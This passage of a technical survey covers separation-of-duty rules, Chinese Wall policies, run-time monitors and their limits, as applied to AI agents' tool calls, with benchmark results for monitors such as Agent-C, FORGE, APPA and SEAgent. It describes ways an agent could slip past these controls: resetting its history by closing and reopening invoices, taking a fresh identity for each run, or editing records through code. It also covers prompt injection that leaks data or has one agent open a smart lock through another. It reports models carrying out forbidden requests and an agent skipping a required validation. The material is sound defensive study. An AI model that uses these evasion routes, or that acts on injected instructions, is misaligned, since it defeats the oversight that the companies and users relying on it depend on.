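| Operational | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Object-based | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Allowed |
| Whole-task, any order | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Allowed |
| Whole-task, fixed order | Allowed | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |

A transaction control expression would give this agent the same results as the object-based rule. It would also stop anyone else from authorising invoice A before someone had verified the delivery.

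Operational separation blocks the harmless verification of invoice B, yet it lets the agent enter and authorise the same invoice. Giving the agent a different pair of roles would only change which combination it could misuse.

The whole-task rule without a fixed order also lets the agent enter and authorise invoice A. It then stops the agent from verifying the delivery, so another party must do that. The company's payment system releases money only after a delivery is recorded, so nobody can yet be paid for goods that never came. But an inflated amount could still be paid, because the other party might check only that the goods arrived. If authorising a payment released the money at once, the rule would act too late to prevent either fraud.

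With a fixed order, the agent can enter and verify invoice A but can't authorise it. A human supervisor would see a matching invoice and delivery record, but the agent would have written both, so the supervisor would need other evidence that the goods had arrived.

Object-based separation fits this task best because any two of these steps are dangerous together. It would be too strict if the task also included harmless steps, such as filing the invoice. The company could then forbid only the dangerous pairs and let the agent do the filing.

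### The Chinese Wall

The rules so far mostly concern several actions on the same object. But reading files about two different companies can also create a conflict of interest. A financial adviser who knows one client's confidential plans shouldn't advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* presented a formal model of this restriction in 1989, when the UK Stock Exchange's version had the force of law.

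Files are grouped by company, and competing companies are grouped into conflict-of-interest classes. A matrix N has a row for each user and a column for each file. Every cell starts as false, and N(u, r) becomes true when user u gains access to file r.

Under the read rule, a user may open a file in either of two cases:

- She has already opened a file about the same company.
- She has not opened any file about a company in that conflict-of-interest class.

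Suppose a firm advises a bank and two competing oil companies, A and B. A new adviser makes these requests:

| Request | Companies whose files she has read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A file about Oil Company A | None | Allowed |
| A file about the bank | Oil Company A | Allowed |
| A file about Oil Company B | Oil Company A and the bank | Denied |
| Another file about Oil Company A | Oil Company A and the bank | Allowed |

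She could have started with either oil company, but the system refuses her access to B because she opened a file about A first. It would have refused her access to A if she had started with B. The firm needs at least two advisers to serve both companies, and even two may not be enough if both start with A.

The read rule alone doesn't stop information from moving indirectly. Suppose a colleague has access to Oil Company B and the bank. If the first adviser copies Oil Company A's plans into one of the bank's files, her colleague can read them there. The write rule therefore lets a user write to a company's files only if the read rule gives her access to them and she can't read confidential files about any other company. The rule exempts sanitised information, which has been disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes.

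*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) objects that this makes the system nearly unusable. An adviser who has read files about two clients can't write to either client's files, even if the two don't compete. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) also finds the rule too restrictive. It proposes relaxing the rule and adding new walls to prevent indirect information flows.

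Sandhu instead distinguishes the adviser from the programs she runs. The firm already has to trust its advisers, since a dishonest one could reveal secrets by telephone. The write rule mainly protects against a malicious program that copies data without the adviser's knowledge. Sandhu therefore lets an adviser work for both the bank and Oil Company A, as long as each program she runs reads and writes the files of only one client.

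One run of an agent resembles such a program because text planted in a client's file could make the agent leak data without its user's knowledge. This is a good reason to give each run access to only one client's confidential files.

Deciding whose history the read rule should use is harder. The rule assumes that readers remember what they read. An agent's run may end without saving anything, but the person who asked for the work can still remember the results. If the system kept a separate history for each run, an adviser could learn both companies' plans by asking one run to summarise Oil Company A's and another to summarise Oil Company B's. Brewer and Nash closed a similar loophole by requiring the history to follow the human user, who could otherwise read both companies' files through different programs.

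### Keeping the history, and deleting it

Nash and Poland suggest storing the history in a label on each object, with one space for every type of operation. Each space contains either a user's name or a marker that the operation is not permitted or not yet done. The system refuses a request if the user's name already appears beside a different operation.

The system can also update the label when the data changes. If someone changes an invoice's amount after a colleague has verified it, the system can erase the colleague's name from the label and require a new verification. Otherwise, an agent could wait for approval of a small invoice and then increase the amount.

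Crampton expected that checking a full history would become too slow in large systems, though he gave no measurements. He proposed keeping a blacklist for each user, containing only the permissions that her past actions rule out. For example, when a user raises a cheque that she may not also issue, the system puts the permission to issue it on her blacklist. Once someone else issues the cheque, the system can delete the entry.

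Crampton's method covers only pairs of permissions because larger groups are harder to handle, though he suggests that an extension might be possible. Suppose a user may use any two of three permissions. After she uses one, blacklisting both of the others would be too strict, because she may still use one of them. If the system blacklisted neither, it would have to remember what she had done.

*Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, by Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, describes a system that keeps a fuller history, independent of sessions. In one example, a bank teller becomes an auditor before the annual audit. She never holds both roles at once, so an ordinary static rule would let her audit her own work. Each MSoD rule applies within a "business context", such as one audit period or one tax refund, however many sessions that takes.

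One kind of rule limits the roles that a user may activate in a context, and another limits the permissions that she may use. They write the second kind as:

MMEP({p₁, …, pₙ}, m, BC)

MMEP stands for "multi-session mutually exclusive privileges", and BC is the business context. The rule stops a user from using m or more of the listed permissions in that context. For the accounts agent, the company could write:

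MMEP({enter, verify, authorise}, 2, "Invoice=!")

The exclamation mark means that the limit applies separately to each invoice. This has the same effect as object-based separation. Changing the 2 to a 3 would give the whole-task rule. An administrator can also list a permission twice to stop one user from using it twice. In the tax refund example, this prevents a manager from giving both required approvals.

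A business context also helps when a task involves several objects. The accounts agent's tools might create an invoice, a delivery record and a payment order. All three can belong to the context "Invoice=4711", whereas a rule that checks only for repeated work on one object would not connect them.

For each action it allows, the system records the user's ID, active roles, operation, target, context and time. It first checks a new request against the ordinary RBAC policy. If the request passes, the system counts how many of the listed permissions the user has already used in that context, and refuses the request if allowing it would bring the total to m. It doesn't record refused requests, since they don't affect later decisions.

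Administrators can name the last step of a process. After the system allows that step, it deletes the history for the process's context and any contexts within it, though a separate audit log keeps a copy. If the policy names no last step, the history stays until an administrator deletes it or a larger process containing that context ends. Chadwick and colleagues say that keeping the history too long affects only performance.

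Deleting the history too early is dangerous because it restores permissions the agent had lost. Suppose the last step is closing an invoice, and the agent can both close and reopen invoices. It could enter an invoice, close it to erase the history, reopen it and authorise the payment. The company should choose a last step that the agent can't perform by itself, or keep the history after the invoice closes.

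### What the models take for granted

All these models work only if the system can tell when two actions come from the same party. Sandhu's 1992 paper assumes that each person has exactly one user identity and makes administrators responsible for ensuring this. Simon and Zurko's system can group several accounts under one person, but it can't detect an account that an administrator has left out. Chadwick and colleagues mention a login service that gives users a new identifier for every session, which would make the history in their model useless unless the service also supplied a permanent ID.

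Agents could easily cause the same trouble. If an agent gets a new identity for each run, it starts every run with a clean history. If ten agents share one account, an action by one could stop the other nine from continuing the task, even if they are meant to check each other's work.

Requiring different identities may not be enough either. Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, let administrators mark certain users as likely to conspire, such as two brothers who should not approve each other's orders. Sandhu argued in 1990 that when programs make the decisions, preparing, approving and issuing a cheque should still be done by three separate programs, and that no single programmer should be able to modify all three.

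The models also assume a fixed list of operations. Nash and Poland's label has room for every type of operation because commercial systems have few types. Sandhu assumes that users can't write to the database directly and must use approved transactions, so that every change leaves a record under a known name. An agent with `run_code` might change a payment record through a program it has just written, and the history might show only that it ran some code.

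Finally, an object must keep the same name throughout the task. Sandhu allows an office to void a voucher and start again with a new one, which starts a new history. In Chadwick and colleagues' system, the application must identify the business context of every request. If it accepts an invoice number from the agent without checking it, a wrong number could attach an action to the wrong history. If Ben enters the same bill twice by mistake, the bill gets two numbers, and object-based separation would let the agent verify the delivery under one and authorise the payment under the other.

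## What can a run-time check enforce, and can it leave a task impossible to finish?

A monitor can check a record of past events, but it has no information about what the agent will do next. It can therefore stop the accounts agent from paying an invoice that the agent entered, but it can't make anyone pay a valid one. If the rules don't suit the people and agents available, the monitor may block every call that would finish the job.

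### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a run breaks at a definite step, after which nothing can put things right. If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the rule, and σ[..i] is the run's first i steps, then a safety property satisfies:

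¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: ¬P(σ[..i] τ)

So if a run breaks the rule, some opening part of it already breaks the rule, whatever continuation τ follows.

The proof starts from the fact that the monitor can observe only a single run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to others. The monitor can't allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make up for it, because the program might stop before those steps. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

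"The agent never authorises payment for an invoice it entered" is a safety property, because any violation happens at the moment of authorisation. "The company eventually pays every valid invoice" is a liveness property, because any unfinished run could still satisfy it. Someone could always pay an overdue invoice tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should intervene. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

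The deadline makes "Pay within 30 days" a safety property, since the company has broken the rule if it hasn't paid when day 31 begins. But a monitor still can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passage of time and incoming email are both only observable, since the monitor can record an email's arrival but can't prevent a stranger from sending it.

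Leaks of information are harder still. Whether a confidential message influenced an outgoing email depends on what the agent would have written if the message had been different, and no single run can settle that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that makes such leaks impossible. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file, and the monitor needs just two states:

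| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt | Allow |

However, the monitor also blocks harmless messages. The rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending, including any that Schneider describes as buried deep in the system. For the accounts agent, "send" must cover `run_code` as well as `send_email` if the agent's programs can reach the network.

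### Refusing, dropping and adding actions

A monitor can refuse an agent's forbidden call and return an error message so that the model can try something else, which is less drastic than ending the whole run. Schneider considered this kind of response and found that it does not let a monitor enforce any additional rules.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, examined more powerful monitors. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do all of these. Ligatti and his co-authors require that any such monitor's output always obey the rule, and that the monitor not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it.

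One of their examples is a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket either before or after they board. If a passenger boards without having shown one, a monitor that can only halt must either let her continue, when she may never show the ticket, or stop her, when she may have been about to. An insertion automaton can instead insert the missing action, showing the driver her ticket, and it does no harm if she shows it again later.

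This extra power depends on treating the altered run as equivalent to the original. Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can drop or insert actions, when it must pass on each permitted action before considering the next and the program might attempt any actions in any order. They say that requiring the monitor to pass on actions one at a time usually suits interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue. An agent is such a program, because it chooses each call based on the result of the last one. Editing can still be convenient, for example to add a log entry before each payment.

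### A monitor for the accounts agent

Suppose the company wants its monitor to enforce three rules:

- The agent may perform only one of the three steps (entering, verifying and authorising) on any invoice.
- Each invoice must go through the steps in that order, once each.
- After a run has read the inbox, it may not send email or run code.

The monitor needs to record the stage of each invoice (new, entered, verified or authorised) and whether the agent has acted on it. It must keep these records after the run ends. It also records whether the current run has read the inbox, and clears this record when a run starts with an empty context window and no saved memory. We assume that programs started with `run_code` can't reach the payment system.

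| Event | Allowed if | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent calls `read_inbox` | Always | Inbox becomes "read" |
| Agent calls `enter_invoice` | Invoice is new | Stage becomes "entered"; agent has acted |
| Agent calls `verify_delivery` | Stage is "entered" and agent has not acted | Stage becomes "verified"; agent has acted |
| Agent calls `authorise_payment` | Stage is "verified" and agent has not acted | Stage becomes "authorised"; agent has acted |
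| Agent calls `send_email` or `run_code` | Inbox is unread | None |
| A colleague performs the next step | The colleague passes a separate check | Stage moves forward by one |

A new invoice has only one possible state, because nobody has acted on it. Each of the three later stages has two, depending on whether the agent has acted. That makes seven states per invoice, and the inbox doubles them to 14. With 100 invoices there are 2 × 7¹⁰⁰ states, or about 6 × 10⁸⁴, which is too many to draw. Schneider solves this by storing the state as a set of variables. Three bits for each invoice and one for the inbox come to 301 bits.

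In a permitted run, the agent starts with invoice A, which the clerk Ben entered. It emails the warehouse to ask whether the goods have arrived, which the monitor allows because the inbox is unread. A warehouse worker then records the delivery. The stage is now "verified" and the agent has not acted on this invoice, so the monitor lets it authorise the payment.

Invoice B arrives by email, and this run goes less well:

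| Event | Decision | Stage of B | Agent has acted on B | Inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the inbox | Allowed | New | No | Read |
| Agent enters B | Allowed | Entered | Yes | Read |
| Warehouse worker verifies B | Allowed | Verified | Yes | Read |
| Agent asks to authorise B | Refused | Verified | Yes | Read |
| Agent asks to email a supervisor about B | Refused | Verified | Yes | Read |

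The company wanted the first refusal. The second also follows correctly from the rules, but it stops the agent from telling the supervisor that there is an invoice to authorise.

### Rules that need order or a count

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it recorded only which events had occurred, not their order or number. This record, which he calls a shallow history, is enough to enforce several well-known policies, including the Chinese Wall.

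It is also enough for all three of the accounts rules, including the one about order. When the agent asks to authorise a payment, the monitor only has to check that the record contains a verification, because any verification already recorded must have come first.

Some rules do depend on the order of events. Suppose a colleague can amend an invoice, and nobody may authorise payment until someone has verified the latest amount. Payment should be allowed after "enter, amend, verify" but not after "enter, verify, amend". Both sequences contain the same three events, so their shallow histories are identical. Fong proves the general point with a rule that permits only the sequences abcd and badc, and their beginnings. After a and b in either order, the shallow history is {a, b}. The monitor must then accept c to permit abcd and d to permit badc, so it also accepts abdc, which the rule forbids.

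A monitor can sometimes get around this by deleting events from its record, such as the verification of an invoice that someone has since amended. Fong shows that deletion lets a monitor enforce some rules it otherwise couldn't, but not every rule it could enforce with a full history. In the accounts monitor, an amendment would move a verified invoice back to "entered", which adds a row to the transition table but no new states.

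A limit of three emails per run needs a counter, because a monitor that records only whether the agent has sent email has the same record after one message as after three. A counter from 0 to 3 multiplies the 14 states for one invoice by four, giving 56. A £10,000 spending limit, counted in whole pounds, would need 10,001 possible values but only one stored number. The monitor could instead record the time of every event. Fong points out that a set of timed events can support any rule that a full history can, because the two are equivalent.

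### When nobody is left to take the next step

A monitor that refused every call would never break a safety property, so the theory of enforceable rules can't show whether a set of rules lets anyone finish the work. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) notes that separation of duty can make a workflow impossible to complete. Fong's *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) likens that outcome to a denial of service.

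*Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) studies this as the workflow satisfiability problem. The problem's inputs are a list of steps, the users eligible for each step, and constraints on who may perform which combinations of steps. The workflow is satisfiable if it has a valid plan, which assigns one eligible user to every step without breaking a constraint.

Suppose agents X and Y are both eligible to enter, verify and authorise invoices, nobody else is available, and a different party must perform each step. With three steps and only two agents, one agent would have to perform at least two, so no valid plan exists. But the monitor would still let X enter an invoice and Y verify it before refusing to let either agent authorise it.

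Suppose agent Z joins and may perform any step, while X and Y may only enter and verify. Either X enters the invoice and Y verifies it, or the reverse, and then Z authorises it. If Z enters the invoice, nobody can authorise it later. Z's action breaks no separation rule, so a monitor that checks only past steps would permit it. A better monitor would permit a step only if the available parties could still complete the remaining ones. This requirement is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it as long as it has the list of steps. An invoice office can supply that list, but an agent that works out its steps as it goes may not be able to.

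The check can be slow in principle. Wang and Li prove that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no method solves such problems quickly in every case. It remains NP-complete even when the only constraints require two steps to have different users. Their proof starts from the problem of colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, with points treated as steps and colours as users. The case with X and Y corresponds to colouring a triangle with two colours, which is impossible.

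Hard instances of this kind have many more steps than users, which is rare in an office. If k is the number of steps and n is the size of the whole problem, Wang and Li's method for "different user" constraints takes time proportional to at most:

kᵏ⁺¹ × n

In a task with k steps, a step with at least k eligible users can be assigned last, because the other steps can occupy at most k − 1 of them. The method therefore only has to try combinations of users for the steps with fewer than k candidates, and there are at most kᵏ such combinations. With three steps, the multiplier is 81, which is trivial for a computer. With ten, it is 100 billion in the worst case.

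Deciding whether a task can be finished is not much harder when some constraints require the same user for two steps, but it is much harder when an organisation defines its own relations between users. Wang and Li give the example of reviewers who must not have a conflict of interest with the person submitting a grant proposal. They show that, with such relations, the problem probably has no method whose difficulty comes only from the number of steps. A company that required two agents to run on different models would be adding a relation of this kind.

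### When someone becomes unavailable

A plan that works on paper can fail when someone goes home or an agent's server breaks down. Wang and Li define three levels of resiliency, each for up to t absences:

| Level | Who may be absent |
|---|---|
| Static | Up to t users, all missing before the work starts |
| Decremental | Up to t users in total, who may leave during the work and don't return |
| Dynamic | Up to t users at any one time, who may leave and return |

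They describe the last two as games in which one player removes users before each step and the other must choose someone from those who remain. The workflow is resilient if the second player can always complete it.

The difference shows up in a small office with four agents, where each invoice again needs three different parties:

| Step | Eligible agents |
|---|---|
| Enter | 1 or 2 |
| Verify | 1 or 3 |
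| Authorise | 2 or 4 |

If any one agent is missing at the start, the other three can complete the invoice, so the office has static resiliency for one absence. But suppose all four are present and agent 1 enters the invoice. If agent 3 then fails, only agent 1 is eligible to verify, and it has already acted. If agent 2 enters the invoice instead, agent 4 might fail and leave no one to authorise. The office therefore lacks decremental resiliency. Making agent 3 eligible to authorise as well would fix this. Agent 2 could then enter the invoice, agent 1 could verify it, and either agent 3 or agent 4 could authorise it. If agent 1 failed before verifying, agent 3 could verify and agent 4 authorise.

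Checking resiliency is generally harder than finding a single plan. Wang and Li prove that the decremental and dynamic versions are PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. They left the exact difficulty of the static version open, and Fong's 2018 paper proved that it is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe lies between the two. With only three steps and four agents, a computer can check every case.

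The number t needs care with AI agents because an outage at one model provider could remove every agent that depends on it, whereas human absences are often independent. An office with ten agents from the same provider might keep working if any one agent broke down, but stop completely during an outage.

### Planning around the rules

In the run with invoice B, there were enough people to finish the job, but the agent couldn't reach them because it had read the inbox. *Conflux* (2026) proposes "exposure planning" for such cases. An agent's permissions can only shrink as it reads from more sources, so it should take sensitive actions first and read untrusted material afterwards or in an isolated branch. This would help with a routine email unrelated to the inbox, but it wouldn't let the agent write to the supervisor about an invoice it had not yet seen.

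Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia that plans in a similar way. It extends an earlier system, FIDES, which stores untrusted text in variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without seeing the text inside. If the agent opens the variable, FIDES treats everything in the context window as untrusted from then on, and many actions require a person's approval.

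FIDES does not tell the model which actions the rules restrict, so the model may open a variable unnecessarily. Prudentia adds the rules to the tool descriptions. Before opening a variable, the agent is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it expects to make next.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the text itself. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a restricted action. Instead of approving ten calls, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent then completes the items without asking again. But if she overlooks a malicious item in the list, her endorsement covers that item too.

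Kolluri and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. These are averages over five runs, and the interventions are totals across all the tasks that the agent completed:

| Model | Completed without human help: FIDES | Completed without human help: Prudentia | Interventions: FIDES | Interventions: Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
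| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia, while GPT-5 needed less than a fifth of the interventions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that reasoning models handle the added complexity better. Newer models have replaced all four, and the pattern suggests that planning would help them too.

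With the extra planning, o4-mini averaged 7.9 turns per banking task instead of 3.4 and used about six times as many input tokens, although most of those were cheaper cached tokens. The experiment had no human approvers. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would grant it, so the results measure how often the agent would interrupt people but not how well people would judge its requests.

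### Recovering from a refusal

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, concentrate on what an agent can do after a refusal. Their system gives each run a label (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive its information and t is its level of trust. When the agent reads something with the label (R′, t′), the run's label becomes:

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

If the accounts agent reads a private mailbox that contains strangers' messages, only accounts staff remain in R, and t falls to "suspicious". Reading more can't undo this, because taking an intersection can't add people to R and taking a minimum can't raise t. APPA calculates the new label before a call runs, so it can block a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it to an outsider in one step.

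Kravchenko and colleagues prove that only four kinds of change can clear a refusal in their model:

- Someone completes a missing earlier step, such as recording a delivery.
- An authority, which may be a person or a program, approves that exact call.
- An approved program transforms or labels the data, for instance by removing personal details.
- The agent moves the reading into an isolated branch.

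Which of these would work depends on the reason for the refusal. APPA searches for a route for the blocked call and reports the available options to the agent. If the company's policy contains a route, the search will find it. Approval applies only to the blocked call, so the agent can't reuse it with a different recipient or amount.

A branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and the same label. It reads the untrusted material and can return its findings in a form the main agent fixed in advance, such as a number within a range or a choice from a list, with no free text. APPA then discards the branch's context. Like a cleaning step between sessions, the fixed form keeps out injected instructions but can still let a wrong number through, so the company has to decide whether to trust the answer.

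These routes account for much of APPA's success on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of attempts. Without branches it completed 56.5%, and without the tool for carrying out suggested remedies it completed 35%. No attack succeeded in any version, so the recovery features did not make the agent less secure in these tests.

Across three models, APPA completed 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp tasks. With the restrictions lifted, the same agent completed 88% to 93%, but attacks succeeded 30% to 38% of the time. Kravchenko and colleagues designed these tasks to exercise APPA's own features, so the results probably overstate its performance. On AgentThreatBench, which they did not design, APPA again stopped every attack but completed only 64% to 77% of tasks, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. Part of that gap came from the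 scoring, which often marked correct answers on three tasks as failures because they lacked an exact phrase.

APPA could solve one of the accounts agent's two problems with invoice B. A branch could read the inbox and return a supplier number, an amount and a delivery reference. If the company chose to trust those fields and let them leave the accounts department, the main agent could enter the invoice and still email the supervisor.

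APPA keeps one log of completed actions for the main agent and all its branches. The company could write a rule that lets an agent authorise a payment only if the log doesn't show that the same agent entered the invoice. An agent that entered the invoice in one branch then couldn't authorise the payment in another. No later action can remove the record, so the payment would need either a different party or an explicit waiver from an authority that the company has allowed to grant one.

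## How well do history-based checks work on AI agents' tool calls?

Since late 2025, several research groups have built monitors that check an AI agent's past actions before allowing its next tool call. The monitors record different things and use different rule languages, but they all check each proposed call against the task state, meaning the facts recorded so far that the rules depend on. If the call passes, the tool runs and the monitor adds the call and its result to the record.

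Each of these monitors is a version of Schneider's, with a list or graph of events as its state.

### Requiring one call before another

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a monitor called Agent-C that enforces the order of calls. It records a list of events. Each event contains the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and some values that Agent-C read from the tool's own database just before the call. Rules take five basic forms:

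| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to tool P must meet a condition |
| Exists | At least one call to P must meet a condition |
| Before | P may run only if Q has already run |
| After | Once P has run, Q must run later |
| Seq | P and then Q must both run at some point |

Their main example is a shop's customer service agent, which must identify a customer before it looks up an order. Using "Before", with o for an order and t and t′ for times, the rule is roughly:

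call(t) = get_order(o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_user ∧ output(t′) = owner(o)

The last condition prevents a customer who has identified herself correctly from asking about someone else's order. The order's owner comes from the shop's database, because the list of past calls might not include it.

Agent-C translates the rules and the events so far into logical formulas. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule, and Agent-C refuses the proposed call if none could. The solver treats any later call as possible, so it would not detect that no eligible party remained to make it. Like any monitor, Agent-C can't force an agent to act. If an agent breaks an "After" rule by stopping too early, Agent-C can only mark the run as failed.

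Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer. These are the results for the two commercial models and the largest of three open-weight ones:

| Model and tasks | Followed policy without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
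| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the policy, as expected when a monitor is tested on the rules it enforces, so the completion figures are more informative. They rose for every model in the table, but partly because a task counted as complete only if the agent also followed the policy. An unprotected agent therefore got no credit for finishing a task by breaking a rule.

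The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different payment method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of the retail tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 3.9%. With Agent-C, both rates were zero.

Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480 in the one set-up the researchers timed, which was Qwen3-32B running on their own machines. With open-weight models, Agent-C saves some work by discarding and regenerating only the faulty part of a call. Commercial providers don't give it enough access to do this, so it has to prompt their models again from the start. When the researchers made the small Qwen3-8B model work that way too, it completed 36.5% of retail tasks instead of 42.1%.

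### Tracing what influenced a call

When several agents work at once, an event can precede a tool call without affecting it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which therefore records messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph, with an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. When a model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from everything in the context window, because it can't tell which parts the model used. This can cause unnecessary refusals, but omitting an edge could hide a violation.

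FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases, where ":-" means "if". This version would stop the accounts agent from leaking private messages to strangers:

- Tainted(e) :- FromStranger(e)
- Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d)
- Deny(a) :- SendsOutside(a), Tainted(a), Private(a)

The second line is recursive, so it tracks a stranger's influence through any number of steps. Similar lines would define "Private". Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite record. Agent-C's richer logic may not, so Agent-C limits its solver to two minutes and blocks any call the solver hasn't approved.

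The graph can also handle rules that depend on order. In one demonstration, a coding agent may not publish its changes until they pass a security scan, and the scan must come after all the edits. This is the same requirement as verifying an invoice again after someone amends it. The agent wrote a search feature with a security flaw and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw, and fixed the code before trying again.

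Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

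Refusals rarely stopped an agent from completing its task. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs and 131 of the 1,368 retail runs, and the agents still completed 76% of those airline runs and 82% of those retail runs. FORGE blocked many of the calls because the agent had skipped a step it could still take, such as looking up a reservation or asking the customer to confirm.

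Completion scores can miss this kind of violation because the benchmark mostly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the unprotected retail runs, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, and 13 of those runs got full marks.

FORGE was also much faster than Agent-C. Its median check took less than a millisecond. With FORGE, the average airline task took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1, and retail tasks took no longer than before.

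In a smaller test, five GPT-4.1 agents worked together to judge whether a type of drug causes or prevents a medical outcome. One agent was allowed to read official drug labels only after getting a supervisor's approval in its current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests across 15 runs. When FORGE was used, it blocked every unapproved request, and the agents still answered correctly every time. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE, up from 59.4 without it, because the agent had to ask for approval and repeat each blocked request.

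### Following a request from agent to agent

Approval by itself doesn't help if one agent can persuade another to misuse its permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user installs a web search agent from an outside developer. The search agent has hidden instructions to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no permission to use the lock, but the smart-lock agent does, so a monitor that checked only the final call would detect nothing wrong.

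Their system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy overrides what individual users and programs would allow. It keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases that have passed information to one another. Each agent, tool and database also has fixed labels, such as how sensitive a tool is and whether anyone has verified an agent. A rule gives a path through the graph, a condition on the labels, and a decision. The rule for this attack is:

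- Path: agent A → any steps → tool B
- Condition: A is unverified, and B's sensitivity is not low
- Decision: deny

SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the lock and blocks the call. The evidence that it stops attacks between agents is a single worked case, because no large benchmark for such attacks was available.

The evidence on prompt injection is broader. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, SEAgent reduced the success rate of the most effective category of attack from 80% to zero.

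Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to test whether SEAgent interfered with ordinary work. With SEAgent, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.7% on tasks with one tool, fell from 79.3% to 71.3% on tasks with two, and rose from 63.4% to 67.9% on tasks with three or more. SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as unverified. It would probably interfere more on AgentDojo, where many tasks require an agent to act on what it has read.

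In a separate multi-agent test, checking the rules took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. But switching on the component that carries information from one user request to the next increased the time for one-tool tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds and reduced accuracy on two-tool tasks from 74.4% to 50.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a drop that Ji and colleagues call modest.

### Checking the right object

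An agent can also perform a required check on the wrong thing. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a recorded run of an agent that processes video for a self-driving car. The agent must estimate the camera's motion, validate the estimate, and then use it to mark moving objects. In this run, it skipped the validation and later checked only the format of the final output. Every call looked normal, but an error in the estimate could have made the car treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

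VIGIL is a monitor for "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can install. With the symbols from the earlier section on history, its rule for this case is roughly:

□((needs_validation(x) ∧ use(x)) ⇒ ◆ validate(x))

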